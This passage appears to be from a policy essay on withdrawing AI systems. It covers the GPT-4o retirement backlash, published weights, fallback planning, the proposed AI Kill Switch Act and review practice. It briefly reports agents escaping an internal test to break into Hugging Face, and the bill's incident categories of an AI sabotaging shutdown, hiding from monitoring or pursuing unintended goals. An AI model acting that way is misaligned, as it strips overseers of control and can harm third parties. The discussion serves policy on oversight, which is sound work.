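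Users began protesting within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. A student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it in their menu by default. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he promised "plenty of notice" if the company removed it again.

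Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the protest's hashtag, #Keep4o, over nine days that August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, 13 percent described depending on it for work, and about 6 percent did both. These figures show that such relationships exist but not how common they are, because the posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had chosen to use the hashtag, and people write more dramatically in public than they might in a survey. Wu's collection is much larger, at 61,846 posts over eight months, but it relies on the same hashtag, and a language model did the final sorting. To track attachment properly, a regulator would have to ask a random sample of users the same questions every year.

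On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would again retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share of 800 million users would be 800,000 people, and it may understate how many wanted the model. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, so if the 0.1 percent is a share of all users, most of them could not choose it. Wu adds that from September 2025 ChatGPT could move an emotional conversation to another model, whatever the user had selected.

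This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Outside developers could still use a version of GPT-4o through the API, but four days later OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. Wu reports that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so anyone who moved to the API to keep a familiar assistant got an older one.

### Why withdrawal gets harder

Some of the protesters objected for practical reasons. They had built their prompts and working routines around GPT-4o's quirks, so switching to a model with better test scores could still disrupt their work. One creative professional quoted by Lai called the sudden removal a huge blow to business. Larger organisations have more to rebuild, because they may have connected an assistant to their records, their customer service and each other's software.

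Alternatives to a system also disappear as it spreads. A firm cancels its old software, the people who did the job by hand retire, and smaller suppliers close. Nobody decides to rule out going back, but each of these changes makes it more expensive.

Users' attachment to a model can also make it harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model planning it. If developers train models partly on what users like, the models they like best will also have the most defenders when somebody wants to withdraw them.

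GPT-4o was still an easy case. The same company supplied the replacement in the same app, and most people had already moved to it. Withdrawing ChatGPT itself, which nobody has tried, would leave 1.2 billion people looking for another supplier in the same week. OpenAI also had six months between its two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o and used feedback from users to improve the newer models, so its first reversal may have been a sensible correction. Lai links much of the anger to the loss of choice, which suggests that companies should give people notice and let them move when it suits them. A regulator withdrawing a dangerous system could not let everyone decide when to stop using it.

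### Published weights

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o because it ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Published weights, by contrast, are a file that anyone can copy. At two bytes for each of its 405 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in just under two hours at one gigabit a second. The copy works without contacting the developer, so the developer can't turn it off and has no reliable list of who has the file.

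A download site can search for identical files by their digital fingerprint, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and people often alter published models to specialise them, shrink them or combine them with others. A warning or an improved version helps only those who choose to act on it, and someone who wants the dangerous abilities will keep the old version.

Governments can still restrict use. MeriTalk describes a bill that would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. A government could also order cloud companies to refuse to run specific models, which matters for the largest ones because few people own enough chips to run them. These measures reduce ordinary use but have much less effect on a determined attacker or a company in another country.

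The same permanence also protects users. A hospital with its own copy of a model keeps it even if the supplier retires the model or goes bankrupt, and GPT-4o's admirers could still use it if OpenAI had published the weights. A published model can therefore be a good backup, provided it is not so capable that anyone would need to recall it.

### Preparing to do without a system

A hospital or a tax office can prepare for losing access to its AI assistant. It needs a fallback supplier whose product uses a different developer's model, since otherwise both products could stop together. Its contract with that supplier should reserve spare capacity in advance, because if a supplier with 60 percent of the market closed, the others would have to carry two and a half times their normal load. The hospital or office could also send the fallback 5 percent of its real work all year, so that the connection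 keeps working and staff know how to use the fallback.

Developers can withdraw a system in stages, just as they can deploy it in stages. Wu cites research on software interfaces that recommends marking a version as obsolete and telling users about alternatives before removing it. OpenAI's help page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar arrangement, in which organisations can keep some older models for a limited transition period.

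Rehearsals show whether the preparations work. A benefits office might handle 1,000 claims a day with an assistant and 600 without it. A five-day shutdown would then leave 2,000 claims waiting, and if the office could process 1,100 a day afterwards, it would need another 20 working days to clear them. The office can establish the figure of 600 only by working a day without the assistant, and it has to be an ordinary day, because results from a quiet one will look too good. Claimants will wait longer during the rehearsal, so the office could start with one team. The same rehearsal provides figures for two of the indicators, reliance and skills.

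For critical services, a regulator could make some of this compulsory. It might require every hospital to treat its urgent cases without AI for a week, and prevent more than half the hospitals in a region from using the same developer's models. Both rules would cost money. Hospitals would have to pay people to practise work that a machine may do better, and some would have to use their second choice of AI assistant.

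Kulveit and colleagues propose broader limits, including human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. They would also tax AI revenue and use some of the money to keep people involved in important sectors. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a limit the more value it sacrifices, and countries that reject the limits may end up with the most powerful economies. They also want to strengthen human influence directly, for example through faster democratic processes and AI delegates that represent people's interests. However, they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

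By their own reasoning, though, precautions that take little effort should last longer than burdensome ones. One rehearsal a year takes about 0.4 percent of an office's working days, so managers have little reason to evade it, whereas a ban on automating the office would give them a much stronger reason.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a power designed for shutting down AI systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

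The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, that the company offers to others through an API or a hosted service, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies with such systems would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

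The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These measures matter to businesses concerned about continuity, an issue that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. But the bill only requires the department to consider them, so the final rules might not include them.

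The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is a system's unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Other kinds are a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Pursuing an unintended goal counts even if it causes no damage, so officials could stretch that category to cover a fairly ordinary mistake by an agent.

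A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the department reconsidered, and the request would fail if officials did not reply within five days, whereas under Gottheimer's bill a lack of reply favours the developer. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. But the bill doesn't limit "other structured testing" to controlled environments.

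The emergency power also does not cover slow harms, such as a decline in doctors' skills, because they are not incidents. A working off switch would still help a regulator that wanted to act on a slow harm under another law. When officials update the bill's definitions, they must consider how companies make model weights available, but no definition can give a company control over other people's copies of published weights.

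On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected as their caucus chair eight days earlier, wanted a vote before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Without one, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in measures such as mandatory kill switches, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

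### When a review becomes a formality

By the time a review falls due, thousands of organisations may depend on the system. Reviewers may approve it, whatever the indicators show, because a refusal would be too disruptive. To refuse, reviewers who approved the system last time would also have to admit that they may have been wrong. Each approval could encourage customers to depend on the system even more.

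Reviews are less trustworthy when the only alternative to approval is a complete shutdown. Reviewers can refuse approval more easily if they have smaller measures available, such as closing the system to new customers, removing one of its permissions or requiring a hospital to retrain its staff. Different people should carry out each review, so that nobody has to overrule their own decision.

A long run of approvals would be some evidence that reviews had become a formality. If one system in ten deserved a refusal or new conditions, competent reviewers would approve 29 in a row only about 5 percent of the time. But a regulator that reviewed six assistants every two years would need almost ten years to complete 29 reviews. Approvals might also be common because developers fix problems before a review. In that case, developers' records should show more repairs in the months before a review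 than at other times.

A quicker test is to give reviewers a file with a serious planted fault and see whether they find it. This checks their attention but not their willingness to refuse. The regulator can test that by publishing, at each review, the result that would lead to a restriction at the next one. For example, the regulator might say that no more hospitals may adopt the assistant if hospitals can treat fewer than 80 percent of urgent cases during a rehearsal. If the next rehearsal gives 70 percent, imposing the restriction counts against the objection, but if the regulator lowers the threshold to 65 percent, the critics are right.
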